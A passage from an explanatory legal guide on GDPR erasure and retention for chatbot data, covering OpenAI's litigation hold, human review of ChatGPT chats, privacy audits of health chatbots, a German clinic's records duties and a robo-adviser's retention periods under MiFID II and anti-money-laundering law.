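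According to Dataconomy, Judge Stein rejected OpenAI's GDPR argument and pointed out that the company's terms of service allow it to keep data for legal reasons. Ines can read there that OpenAI may keep a chat, but a company cannot create an exception to Article 17 in its own terms.

Exception (e) is more promising for OpenAI. It covers data necessary for legal claims and does not specify whose claims or limit them to European courts, so the publishers' claims could count. Because Ines's chat concerns her health, OpenAI would also need an exception under Article 9, which has a similar one for legal claims.

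OpenAI could hardly tell a European regulator that it needed every deleted chat for the case, because it had told the court that the data were almost entirely irrelevant and had offered narrower alternatives. The October 2025 agreement further weakens the argument for necessity, since the publishers gave up nearly all the European data and continued their lawsuit.

OpenAI could argue that it had no real choice while the order was in force, because an American court can punish a company that disobeys. A regulator might well consider this when setting a fine. But the order does not make the data necessary for the claims, and if a foreign order were always enough, exception (b)'s limit to EU and national law would mean very little. The better view is that exception (e) can cover chats from accounts with a plausible link to the case, such as those on the publishers' list, but not every chat that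 someone in Europe deleted that summer.

On its website, OpenAI evaded the question of whether the order violated the GDPR, saying that it had to follow the law and that the publishers' demand did not match its privacy standards.

OpenAI did handle the stored data sensibly. It separated the chats and restricted access, which limits the harm to Ines even if the company had no right to keep them. The EDPB's audit criticises controllers that lawfully refuse erasure but leave the data where employees can still use it.

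If OpenAI acted as a processor for the shoe shop's chats, its position would have been weaker still, because a processor's duty under Article 28 to delete data at the end of the service has no exception for legal claims. The shop would have avoided this problem with an agreement that OpenAI stores nothing.

### Retention terms for chatbot users

OpenAI's deletion periods look much the same across its products. What differs is who controls the data, as Lightcap's 2025 statement explains.

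| OpenAI product | Who decides on deletion | When OpenAI removes the data | Covered by the 2025 order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The user | Within 30 days of deletion | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team, later renamed Business | Each user in the team | Within 30 days of deletion | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The organisation's administrators | Within 30 days of deletion | No |
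| Programming interface, ordinary terms | The business customer, for data its application stores | After 30 days, for OpenAI's logs | Yes |
| Programming interface, zero data retention | Nobody, as OpenAI stores nothing | Not applicable | No |

For the products that store data, the 30-day limit does not apply if the law requires OpenAI to keep a chat. For Enterprise accounts, the employer's administrators decide how long chats stay in the system.

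How long OpenAI keeps deleted chats is separate from the rules on training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and consumers can opt out through a setting. Ines needs to change that setting before she writes something sensitive, because deleting a chat does not undo any training on it.

In 2025, Jennifer King and other Stanford researchers compared the privacy policies of six large American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies often left out essential information, so the researchers could establish only what the companies disclosed.

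### The people who read the chats

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the contractors cannot see usernames, but they do see a summary of the user's memories above the message. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

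OpenAI says that a filter removes personal information first, but warns in its description of the filter that it can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when context is limited. The summary makes such failures more serious. A question about a drug's side effects that may not identify anyone by itself might do so if the reviewer can also see the writer's city and hobbies.

When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic said that it reviews chats only from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a line telling users that people review some saved chats. Of the three, Anthropic's approach, as the company describes it, gives users the most control. Google's notice is at least in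 the product, where users are more likely to read it than on a help page.

Constantin points out that OpenAI would still have a duty to inform users even if it argued that its contractors can't identify anyone. In its September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU Court of Justice held that this duty applies when the controller collects the data and depends on what the controller knows, even if the recipient cannot identify the person. The EDPB has chosen this duty as the subject of its joint inquiry for 2026.

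Human review also creates more data to erase. A contractor's score for one of ChatGPT's replies is mainly information about the model, but if the contractor adds that the user has multiple sclerosis and seems frightened, that note is about Ines, and a request under Article 17 should cover it. OpenAI can find the note only if it has kept a link between the review and the original chat. Removing the link protects Ines from a curious contractor, but it can also prevent OpenAI from finding the note when she asks for her data to be erased.

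## Health chatbots: legal duties and reported gaps

So far Ines has mentioned her multiple sclerosis to a shoe shop's chatbot and to general assistants. Other services routinely ask about illness. With a symptom checker, she answers a series of questions and gets a list of possible causes, or advice on how soon to see a doctor. A wellbeing or therapy chatbot offers exercises, a mood diary or a sympathetic conversation. Many people also ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT health questions. All these services handle health data, but they differ in who is responsible for the data and which exception to Article 9 that organisation can use.

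### Who is responsible, and under which exception

A symptom checker is a medical device under EU Regulation 2017/745 if its maker intends it for diagnosis. The maker's labels, instructions and advertising determine the intended purpose, so a disclaimer that the app does not give medical advice is of little use if the maker advertises it as providing a diagnosis. The maker of a wellbeing app can stay outside these rules by avoiding medical claims, but its duties under the GDPR stay the same.

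| Service | Controller | Likely exception in Article 9 | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom checker offered to the public | Its maker | Explicit consent | Yes, if used on a large scale |
| Symptom checker on a clinic's website | Clinic, with the maker as processor | Medical diagnosis and care | Yes for a hospital, perhaps not for a doctor who works alone |
| Wellbeing or therapy app | Company that runs the app | Explicit consent, or medical care if a professional bound to secrecy is responsible | Yes, if used on a large scale |
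| General chatbot asked about health | AI laboratory that offers it | Explicit consent | Yes |

The exception for medical care requires a professional bound to secrecy and either a law or a contract with a health professional that provides for the processing. A company does not meet these conditions by calling its chatbot a therapist. Clinics can meet them easily. The *Privacy statement* of Terveystalo, a Finnish chain of clinics, lists diagnosis and treatment among its purposes.

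Woebot and Limbic, which Georgiou, Lu and colleagues studied in *What's On Your Mind?* (2026), require an invitation from a healthcare provider or another organisation, and their chatbots feed into a clinician's work. The clinician's employer is then probably the controller and can rely on the exception for care. Wysa combines a chatbot with optional human coaches or therapists. Its maker would need explicit consent for the chatbot. It could use the exception for care only for sessions with someone who has a legal duty of secrecy, which a coach may not have.

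The GDPR requires an impact assessment for large-scale use of health data. Its recitals exclude an individual doctor's patient files from that category, but the exclusion doesn't cover an app with 100,000 users. A laboratory that develops a general chatbot should cover health questions in its assessment, even if they are a small share of all questions, because it can easily foresee them.

### How far "data concerning health" reaches

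The GDPR's definition of health data covers physical and mental health, including the provision of health care. The EU Court of Justice had to decide how broadly this definition applies in a dispute between two German pharmacists. The operator of the Lindenapotheke sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon's marketplace. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-21/23, Lindenapotheke*, a competitor sued under unfair competition law, arguing that the order data were health data and that the pharmacy was using them without consent. Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* explains that the competitor wanted these sales banned until customers could consent beforehand.

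One reasonable argument against the claim was that an order for ibuprofen reveals little about the buyer, since people also buy painkillers to keep in a cupboard or for a relative. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought conclusions drawn from such orders were too hypothetical.

The Court disagreed on 4 October 2024. It held that the customer's name, delivery address and choice of medicine are together health data if they allow conclusions about a person's health. It is enough that the customer will probably take the medicine. The data also count as health data when the customer orders for someone else, as datenrecht.ch notes.

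A chatbot's operator usually receives more health information than a pharmacy does. An order for tablets gives the pharmacy a product name and an address, whereas a user who asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her multiple sclerosis drug reveals her diagnosis, her treatment and possibly a current complaint. A pharmacy student might ask a similar question for an essay, and the operator can't reliably tell the two apart. Since the Court accepts a probable link to a person's health as sufficient, it would be wise to treat both questions as health data. Even having an account with a depression app suggests something about the user's health.

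The Court also ruled that national law may let competitors enforce the GDPR, a question that MediaLaws' *Comment on CJEU C-21/23 "Lindenapotheke"* discusses. In Germany, a company that asks properly for consent could therefore sue the provider of a rival health chatbot for failing to ask.

### What researchers found in the apps

Audits of health apps predate today's chatbots. *Privacy, Data Sharing, and Data Security Policies of Women's mHealth Apps* (2022) reviewed 23 apps. Twenty shared data with third parties, and seven gave users no way to request deletion of past data. *On the privacy of mental health apps* (2022) noted that most earlier studies had examined only written policies or the permissions apps request, neither of which shows what an app does in use.

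Three newer studies focus on chatbots or on apps that increasingly include them: the study by Georgiou and colleagues, *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) by Wairimu and Iwaya, and *Can I Trust This Chatbot?* (2025) by Yener, Chen and colleagues.

| | Georgiou and colleagues | Wairimu and Iwaya | Yener and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 25 therapy and coaching apps | 16 health chatbots | 12 health chatbots |
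| Method | Code, network traffic and policies | Code, network traffic and policies | Sign-up, settings and policies |
| Privacy policy | All 25 had one | 14 had a publicly accessible one | 6 showed one at sign-up |
| Deletion | 24 offered some route | 13 policies covered it | 3 let users download health data; no count for deletion |
| Third parties | All 20 apps tested in use contacted a tracking service | 15 contained trackers | Not tested |
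| Legal basis | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The empty last row is a serious gap for GDPR purposes, because a health app without valid explicit consent usually has no right to the data. Two of the studies also took their apps from American stores, and the same apps may show European users a consent screen that the researchers never saw.

Georgiou and colleagues ran the most thorough tests, in July and August 2026. They searched each app's code for trackers, which are ready-made components that send data to another company for purposes such as usage statistics, crash reports or advertising. They also used 20 of the apps on a phone and recorded which servers it contacted. The other five needed an access code. Two language models extracted the claims in each privacy policy, and the researchers checked the results against their own reading.

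The apps contained 127 trackers, counting a tracker once for each app it appeared in, and their policies named 19 of them. Only one policy named all of its app's trackers. Talkie, a companion app, contained 21 trackers, and its policy named none. Of the 20 apps tested in use, 14 contacted at least one service for advertising or for measuring which advertisement had brought in a user.

These figures do not directly show GDPR violations. Article 13 lets a controller name categories of recipients instead of individual companies, although regulators' guidelines expect the categories to be as specific as possible. Contact with a crash-reporting service is also less worrying than contact with an advertising network. The researchers could mostly see whom the apps contacted, but not what they sent. They typed a marked phrase into the chatbots to trace it, and in the five apps where they could read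 the traffic, the phrase went to the app's own servers. The study is good evidence of undisclosed contact with advertising companies, but it does not show that those companies received conversations.

Android gives each phone an advertising ID that apps share, so a company with trackers in a therapy app and a shopping app can connect the two. It can then infer, without reading any messages, that the shopper is looking for psychological help. After the *Lindenapotheke* ruling, that inference is probably health data. Nine of the 25 apps contained Facebook's component, and six of those nine did not name Facebook in their policies.

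The problem is worse because nine of the 20 apps showed people mental health screening questions before they had created an account. Four apps showed new users assurances that their answers, nicknames or conversations were private or confidential, but contained trackers not listed in their policies. A user who relies on such an assurance has hardly given informed consent to the tracking.

Wairimu and Iwaya also found that three of their 16 chatbots used databases that anyone with the link could open without a password. One of these exposed prompts and the chatbot's replies, although the researchers couldn't tell whether they came from real users or from tests. Another problem was undisclosed tracking. One app's policy acknowledged two outside services, but its code contained 15 trackers. In the worst theft of therapy records so far, which did not involve a chatbot, criminals released the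 records of about 36,000 patients of the Finnish psychotherapy provider Vastaamo in 2020 and blackmailed many of them. An open database of therapy chats would make the same crime easier.

In the sample of Yener and colleagues, only two of the 12 apps let users refuse data sharing at sign-up. Five did not mention the GDPR in their policies, which matters little because a controller has to give users specific information but need not name the regulation. It matters more that only five apps told users how long they would store their data, because Article 13 requires a controller to state the period or the criteria for setting it. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* (2025) adds that the policies of such services were hard to read and unclear about encryption.

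### Deletion by email, and suppliers without a name

Almost every app that Georgiou and colleagues examined accepted deletion requests, but only eight had a built-in delete function, and 15 accepted requests only by email. An email request creates a new record, in the user's mailbox and the company's, that she used a therapy app and wants to hide it. A built-in delete function avoids this and costs little to build.

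*Quality and Privacy Policy Compliance of Mental Health Care Apps in China* (2025) cites a German study in which app providers fulfilled only slightly more than half of the deletion requests sent by email. The Chinese study covered 115 apps under Chinese law. Ninety provided for deletion or anonymisation when a user closed the account, but only two promised to notify third parties that had received the data. Article 19 of the GDPR requires this notification. For a chatbot, the most important third party is usually the company that runs the language model.

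Users often can't find out which outside company provides a chatbot's AI. Of the 25 policies in the study by Georgiou and colleagues, 14 mentioned outside AI providers, but only five of those named them. The other nine used phrases such as "AI services". The policies of Talkie, Ash and Neurofit, whose main feature is a chatbot, mentioned no outside provider. These companies may run their own models, so the omission alone doesn't show that they left a provider out.

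A list of named providers may also be inaccurate. The journal app Rosebud named OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq, but a file that the app downloaded also listed a Google model. The coaching app Rocky sent the text of each spoken reply to an Amazon service that turned it into audio. These replies can easily repeat what the user has just confided. Rocky's policy mentioned neither Amazon nor speech synthesis, so if Ines asked Rocky to erase her data, she would not know to ask about the audio files.

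The providers of Noah, Pi, 7 Cups and Youper stated that they train AI on what users write, while those of Stoic and Wysa ruled it out. The providers of seven other apps mentioned AI but said nothing about training. The Belgian decision on companion chatbots suggests that explicit consent is the only safe legal basis for such training, and companies cannot obtain that consent through a sentence in a privacy policy.

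### Finnish fines for tracking

Finland's regulator has fined health services for tracking of the kind these audits describe. On 27 May 2025 it reprimanded the pharmacy company Yliopiston Apteekki and fined it €1.1 million. MLex's *Finnish pharmacy fined for GDPR violations in online services* (2025) reports that from 2018 to 2022 the pharmacy's website passed customers' choices of medicine, together with user identifiers, to Google and Meta through cookies and other tracking tools. A doctoral researcher at the University of Turku had analysed the network traffic of online pharmacies and alerted the regulator, according to the EDPB's *Finnish SA*.

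The authority relied on Article 25 as well as the principles in Article 5 and the security rules in Article 32. It therefore treated the trackers as a fault in the shop's design, which a better privacy notice alone would not have fixed.

A smaller fine followed in October 2026. Holzhofer's *33.000 Euro Bußgeld gegen Mindemo Oy* (2026), an entry in a German database of fines, reports a €33,000 fine for passing health data to third parties through cookies. The entry does not identify Mindemo's service. The Finnish regulator's decision of 2 October 2026, *Terveydenhuollon verkkoajanvarauspalvelun seurantateknologioihin liittyvä henkilötietojen käsittely*, concerns tracking technologies in an online healthcare appointment service. This is probably the same case because the subject and date fit, but the decision's title names no company.

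Neither service was a chatbot, but a chatbot can have the same fault. Suppose a clinic puts a booking chatbot on a page whose address contains the words "multiple-sclerosis", and an advertising tool on that page sends the address and an identifier to another company. That company can infer Ines's illness even if the chatbot is secure. The clinic can prevent this by removing advertising tools from every page where patients chat or book, which needs no new technology.

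According to Enforcement Tracker, Finland's regulator fined a company €122,000 in December 2022 because it had no sufficient legal basis for processing some of the health data its products handled, such as heart rate. The three audits did not measure whether there was a legal basis for processing.

### Health features in general chatbots

In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT for health questions. Users can connect fitness apps and, in the United States, medical records. The launch excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI promised to keep conversations in this area apart from other chats and not to train its foundation models on them.

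While that exclusion lasts, Europeans get neither the feature nor its stricter terms. They can still ask about their health in an ordinary chat, so European health data can still reach the chatbot. If Ines asks ChatGPT about her drug this way, OpenAI's usual consumer terms apply, which allow training on her chats unless she has switched it off.

The GDPR would not prohibit such a feature in the EU. OpenAI would need Ines's explicit consent before she connected her medical record, and separate consent to use it for anything other than answering her. If it advertised the feature for diagnosis, it would also have to comply with the rules on medical devices. A laboratory could offer a similar service through an agent that searches a user's email for test results, within the limits on training that the Irish regulator described in its December 2026 statement.

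### When a clinic keeps the record and the supplier deletes its copy

Suppose a German clinic uses an outside supplier's chatbot to question patients before an appointment. On 12 January 2026 a patient, Ines, tells it that her left leg has been numb for three days and that she takes a drug for multiple sclerosis. She also tells it that she is afraid of losing her job and that her sister is getting divorced. The chatbot writes a summary for the doctor, who examines Ines, diagnoses a relapse and prescribes steroids. The treatment ends on 20 January. On 1 March she asks the clinic and the supplier to erase everything about the visit.

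The clinic must refuse to erase the medical record. Section 630f of the German Civil Code requires it to document her medical history, the examination, the diagnosis and the treatment. It must keep these records for ten years after the treatment ends, here until 20 January 2036. Other countries set different periods. Because the duty comes from national law, the exception in Article 17(3)(b) applies. If an entry is wrong, the doctor can correct it, but the original wording must remain recognisable.

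This duty does not cover everything Ines typed. Her sister's divorce does not belong in a neurological record, but her fear of losing her job might if the doctor considered stress when choosing the treatment.

| Data | Who holds them | What happens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's notes, diagnosis and prescription | Clinic | Kept until at least 20 January 2036 |
| Summary that the doctor used | Clinic | Kept as part of the record |
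| Full conversation | Clinic | Deleted, unless the doctor relied on passages missing from the summary |
| Full conversation and logs | Supplier | Deleted on the clinic's instruction |
| Messages sent to the language model | AI laboratory | Deleted on the supplier's instruction |
| Invoice | Clinic | Kept for tax purposes |

The supplier can't rely on the clinic's ten-year retention duty to keep its own copy of the same data, because Section 630f binds whoever treats the patient, which the supplier doesn't do. One complete record in the clinic's own system also satisfies the German rule, so a second copy on the supplier's server isn't necessary.

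Before any deletion, the clinic should check that its record contains the summary and anything else the doctor relied on. If the only copy is on the supplier's server, deleting it at once would break German law. The clinic then tells the supplier to delete the data, and the supplier passes the instruction on to the laboratory. Once both have confirmed, the clinic can tell Ines what has been deleted, what remains and why. It has until 1 April, unless the case is complex enough for an extension. If Ines writes only to the supplier, the supplier should forward her request to the clinic, since it acts for the clinic and can't decide alone.

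The outcome would be different if Ines had used the supplier's own app at home. The supplier would be the controller, relying on her explicit consent. If she withdrew that consent, the supplier would normally have to erase the conversation, because it would have no patient record to keep. A supplier that also employs licensed therapists would have to separate their records from the chatbot's logs.

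Others may also be able to use the record the clinic keeps. *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data* (2026) criticises the EU for moving towards secondary uses of health data without explicit consent through the European Health Data Space. Most of the Space's rules on secondary use apply from March 2029. Researchers and companies will then be able to apply for access to patient data, including to train AI, and patients will be able to opt out. Ines can't have her record erased before 2036, but she can use that opt-out.

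### Safety monitoring and quality control

Short retention makes rare failures harder to study, and these failures are far more serious in a health chatbot than in a shop's. Someone can die if a symptom checker mistakes their stroke for a migraine, so providers have good reason to keep some conversations. Replika's policy, as Georgiou and colleagues describe it, rules out training third-party models on users' messages but allows the company to train its own safety algorithms on anonymised portions of them. It is doubtful that those portions are really anonymous, because people are easy to identify from their chats.

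Regulation 2017/745 requires the maker of a medical device to collect and analyse experience with the device after it goes on sale, and to report serious incidents. Article 9(2)(i) of the GDPR permits the use of health data to ensure the quality and safety of medical devices where EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards, and Article 17(3)(c) contains a matching exception to the right to erasure. If the clinic's chatbot had told Ines to ignore a dangerous symptom and she had come to harm, its maker could justify keeping that conversation for the investigation. The maker of a wellbeing app outside the device rules has no such duty and will usually need consent.

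Even a good safety reason doesn't justify keeping every chat for years. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 2,000. Reviewers have only a 14 per cent chance of finding an example if they read 300 conversations, but a 95 per cent chance if they read 6,000. A service with 1,000 conversations a day collects that many in six days, so the company could review a large sample quickly, keep the failures and delete the rest. This works less well for harm that appears late, such as when a chatbot dismisses a symptom of cancer and the diagnosis comes a year later. The company can keep the old version of the model and test it on invented patients, but this may not reproduce the exact conversation that went wrong.

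Quality control also has to cover components that developers take from other companies. Georgiou and colleagues sent their findings to the makers of all 25 apps on 15 November 2026, and three had replied by 19 November. Limbic said its app does not use the microphone. It said that another firm's customer support component had added the microphone permission automatically, and that it would remove the permission. Noah said its app does not use the camera or activity permissions it declares, and that it had asked its developers to correct them.

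Hapday went furthest in its response, accepting that its policy should have named the outside services. It took three days to publish a new version, on 18 November, which lists the services, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as AI providers, along with the data each may receive and why. Four days is too short to judge the 22 companies that had not yet answered, but Hapday's reply shows that naming the recipients is not technically difficult.

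## A robo-adviser's client asks for erasure

The German clinic had a single retention period for its medical records, ten years. An investment firm keeps records under several laws whose retention periods start on different days, so a former client who asks for erasure may get a different answer for each record.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, supervises how national regulators apply MiFID II, the directive on investment services. Under its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, robo-advice includes both investment advice and portfolio management, even if the service is only partly automated. A client who receives advice decides whether to follow the software's recommendations, while a portfolio management client gives the firm a mandate that lets the software trade without asking her each time.

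Suppose Ines opened an account in early 2020 with €10,000. The questionnaire asked about her finances and plans, and what she would do if her portfolio lost a fifth of its value. The software gave points for each answer. A cautious design calculates one score for the loss a client can afford and another for the loss she is willing to accept, then uses the lower. Ines scored four out of five on the first and three on the second, so the software put her in risk category 3.

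Many robo-advisers then apply some version of portfolio theory, which weighs the expected return against how much returns vary. If there are only two funds, one of shares and one of safe bonds, the proportion to hold in shares is

w = (μ − r) / (λσ²)

where μ is the expected return on shares, r the return on the bonds, σ the standard deviation of share returns and λ the client's aversion to risk. If the firm expects shares to return 4 percentage points more than bonds, with a standard deviation of 16 per cent, and category 3 corresponds to a λ of 2.6, the result is 0.04 / (2.6 × 0.0256), or 60 per cent. Doubling λ halves it to 30 per cent. In this design, all of Ines's answers affect her portfolio through a single number.

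She therefore started with €6,000 in shares and €4,000 in bonds. If the shares gain 30 per cent and the bonds stay level, shares make up €7,800 of €11,800, or 66 per cent. A firm that tolerates a deviation of five percentage points would now rebalance by selling €720 of shares and buying bonds, and each trade would add to the records about her.

### Why the firm has to ask

A robo-adviser can't drop the question about income to protect its clients' privacy. ESMA's *Final Report* (2022) explains that Article 25(2) of MiFID II requires a firm to assess whether an investment suits the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives, and to obtain the information it needs to do so. This includes the client's ability to bear losses and tolerance for risk, on which ESMA says MiFID II strengthened the earlier rules.

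Under Article 54 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), the information a firm needs for its assessment must include, where relevant, the client's regular income and its source, her assets and financial commitments, how long she wants to invest and for what purpose. A firm that doesn't obtain the necessary information may not make a recommendation. Using software does not reduce the firm's responsibility for the assessment.

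Data minimisation still limits how much detail the firm can ask for. If its scoring formula treats every income between €40,000 and €50,000 alike, Ines can tick that band instead of giving her exact income of €42,000. She may need her savings early because of her multiple sclerosis, but the firm only has to know when she might need them. Asking only for a date keeps health data out of her file. However, bands treat people just below and just above a boundary as very different, and a firm that asks too little risks giving unsuitable advice.

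The suitability questions may become simpler. ESMA (2026) collected views on what puts people off investing. According to a summary by the law firm Harneys, many respondents found the suitability assessment burdensome, and ESMA wants to simplify it, especially for straightforward products and digital services. In August 2026 the European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026) asked how to implement the changes to MiFID II under the EU's Retail Investment Strategy, a package intended to get more people to invest.

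### Seven records and their dates

Ines closed her account on 31 March 2023. On 1 December 2026 the firm receives her request to erase everything. The one-month deadline to answer would end on 1 January 2027, but that is a public holiday, so the EU's general rules on time limits extend it to Monday 4 January.

The table assumes that there is no dispute, that no authority has asked for longer retention and that national law keeps to five years.

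| Record | Rule | Last day on which the firm can justify keeping it | Answer to Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Anti-Money Laundering Directive, Article 40 | 31 March 2028 | We must keep them until then |
| Suitability report of 15 September 2022 | MiFID II, Article 16(6), with a national five-year period | 15 September 2027 | We must keep it until then |
| Orders from April 2020 to March 2023 | MiFIR, Article 25, and Anti-Money Laundering Directive, Article 40 | 31 March 2028 | We must keep them until then |
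| Advisory chat of 12 February 2021 | MiFID II, Article 16(7) | 12 February 2026 | We have deleted it, later than we should have |
| Marketing profile | No duty to keep it | 1 December 2026 at the latest | We have deleted it |
| App analytics | No duty to keep them; the firm's own 14-month limit | 31 May 2024 | We have deleted them |
| Model trained on questionnaire answers | No duty to keep her answers for training | 1 December 2026 at the latest, for the training copy | We have deleted the copy; the model needs a separate check |

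For the first three records, the firm relies on the exception for legal obligations in Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR.

**Identity documents.** Directive (EU) 2015/849 requires the firm to keep the documents it used to identify Ines for five years after the business relationship ends, and then to delete the personal data unless national law provides otherwise. A member state may add up to five years if it has assessed this as necessary and proportionate. Germany starts the five years at the end of the calendar year in which the relationship ended, which would move the date to 31 December 2028. Article 41 of the directive prohibits the firm from using these data commercially in the meantime. Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, which will apply from 10 July 2027, also sets a five-year period.

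**The suitability report.** Article 16(6) of the European Union's MiFID II requires firms to keep records of all services and transactions that are sufficient for supervision, but gives no number of years. Article 72 of the European Commission's delegated regulation sets no period either. It prescribes how firms store records and refers to a minimum list, which the European Commission (2021) has since replaced. National law must therefore set the period, and five years is a common choice. If the national period runs from the end of the relationship instead of the date of the report, the firm can keep the report until 31 March 2028. To refuse Ines's request properly, the firm should cite the national provision, because MiFID II alone doesn't explain the date.

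MiFIR, the regulation that accompanies MiFID II, requires firms to keep data on orders and transactions, including the client's identity, for five years, as set out in ESMA's *Article 25 Obligation to maintain records*. Under that rule alone, the retention period for an order of 3 April 2020 would have ended in April 2025. But the firm must also keep the records needed to identify her transactions until five years after the relationship ended, so it must keep records of even the oldest trades until 31 March 2028. National accounting law may require it to keep some of them longer.

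**The advisory chat.** Ines had asked whether to move another €2,000 into shares. Article 16(7) covers calls and electronic messages intended to lead to a client order, even if no order follows. It would not cover a chat about a forgotten password. Firms must keep the covered records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, for example during a complicated investigation (ESMA's *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2016)). Under Article 76 of the delegated regulation, the period starts when the firm creates the record, not when the client leaves. The firm should therefore have deleted the chat almost ten months before Ines wrote. If it applied "five years after closure" to her whole file, it would keep the chat more than two years too long.

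**The marketing profile.** The firm should treat a request to erase everything as including an objection to direct marketing, which it must honour without weighing its own interests against the client's. Without the objection, it could probably have justified trying to win her back for a few months, but hardly for three and a half years. It may keep a coded version of her email address on a do-not-contact list so that it doesn't write to her again after buying an address list.

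The **app analytics** show which screens Ines opened and when. Under its own schedule, the firm should have deleted them in May 2024. It must delete them and tell its analytics supplier to do the same. It can keep totals such as the number of visitors per month.

The firm can delete Ines's row from the training data, but the trained model may still contain information about her, depending on its type. A scoring formula with 12 weights, fitted to the answers of 50,000 clients, is very unlikely to reveal her income. A method that compares each new client with the most similar earlier ones has to store those earlier clients' answers, so the firm must delete her row from the model too. Deleting a row is easy compared with removing a sentence from a language model.

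The reply should give Ines these dates. The investing app getquin promises in the chatbot section of its *Privacy Policy* to delete what users enter once the legal basis ends, except for data needed for the contract or subject to statutory retention periods. That is a fair description of the law, but a former client can't work out from it when her own data will be deleted.

### Keeping records in case of a lawsuit

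The firm might want to keep the chat anyway, in case Ines sues over bad advice. Article 17(3)(e) permits this if the chat is necessary for legal claims. The chat may be the only evidence of what the firm told her, and clients sometimes discover a loss late. In Germany, a claim that a client doesn't know about can survive for up to ten years, which in this case would be until early 2031.

The five-year period in Article 16(7) doesn't rule this out, since it sets how long firms must keep records for supervision, not when every other use has to end. But if the mere possibility of a lawsuit were enough, firms could keep every client's chats for ten years, and the condition that the data be necessary would exclude very little. A firm has a much better case if Ines has complained, or if its own review has found a mistake in the advice it gave her. For other clients, the suitability report will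 usually show the basis of the recommendation with far less personal detail than the chats.

An industry code can't settle the matter either. German credit agencies had agreed in a code of conduct to store data on discharged debts for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted the same data after six months. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in December 2023 that the agencies could not keep the data for longer than the register did.

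### Someone who never became a client

Ines's colleague Paul filled in the same questionnaire on 20 October 2026, entered his email address, looked at the proposed portfolio and left. On 1 December, he also asks for erasure. He has no account, so the firm has no orders or closing date on record for him, and it never checked his identity.

The firm could use his answers to prepare an offer he had requested. If the offer was open for 30 days, that purpose ended on 19 November, and the firm should delete the answers without waiting for him to ask. Walton notes in *GDPR and financial advice* that people can ask a firm to delete their information even if they never had any interest in it.

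However, Article 16(6) of MiFID II also mentions obligations towards potential clients, and a firm can make a personal recommendation to a potential investor. If the website told Paul that this particular portfolio suited him, the firm may have given him investment advice and may have to keep a record of it. It would then have to store his financial details for perhaps five years, until October 2031, although he spent only ten minutes on the website.

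The firm can largely avoid this by design. It can show visitors general examples of portfolios and make a personal recommendation only after they register. It can also run the preliminary questionnaire in the visitor's browser, so the answers never reach its servers. It then couldn't remind Paul to finish his application, which is presumably why many firms ask for an email address early.

From July 2027, under the new anti-money laundering regulation, the five years will also run from the date a firm refuses to enter into a business relationship. This applies to applicants the firm turns away after checking them, not to people like Paul who leave of their own accord.

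### Restricted archives and automatic expiry

Between the closure of an account and the last expiry date, the firm needs its records only for supervision, money laundering checks and possible disputes. On 1 April 2023 it could have moved Ines's file to a restricted archive. The marketing department, the advisers and the chatbot would have lost access, and a few compliance employees would have had to enter a reason, which the system would log, before opening the file. Such an archive also lets the firm refuse erasure without continuing to use the data as before. The archived data is still valuable to thieves, so it needs the same security as live accounts.

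Each record in the archive should have its own expiry date. For every retention duty that applies to the record, the software adds the retention period to the duty's starting date, then uses the latest result. For the order of 3 April 2020, the results are 3 April 2025 and 31 March 2028, so the software deletes the order after 31 March 2028. The chat has only one result, 12 February 2026. If the regulator asks for records to be kept for seven years or Ines files a complaint, an employee can suspend deletion of the records concerned and set a date to review the suspension.

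Article 72 requires firms to store records so that nobody can manipulate them, and many firms therefore use media on which data cannot be overwritten. However, a firm cannot erase data that is locked permanently, so each record needs its own lock that ends on that record's expiry date. If the firm stores all clients' chats from one day in a single locked file, one client's complaint would block the deletion of everyone else's chats.

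With automatic expiry, a wrong closing date could also make the software delete identity documents early, which the firm can't undo. Having an employee check a short report of upcoming deletions before they run reduces this risk and takes little effort.

### Does Article 22 cover an automated portfolio?

Before the firm deletes anything, Ines may want to know why its software put 60 per cent of her money in shares. Her right to an explanation is strongest if Article 22, the rule on solely automated decisions with significant effects, applies. The EU Court of Justice has interpreted it in two cases about credit scores.

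The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a lender that refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. On a narrower reading, the agency would have owed no explanation because it made no decision, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

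A robo-adviser that manages portfolios without human review clearly makes automated decisions. Whether they affect the client significantly depends on the money involved. Suppose software wrongly puts 60 per cent of a client's savings in shares instead of 30 per cent, and shares then fall by 30 per cent while bonds stay level. If her savings are €40,000, the mistake costs her €3,600, slightly more than a month of Ines's gross income, but if they are €500, it costs her €45.

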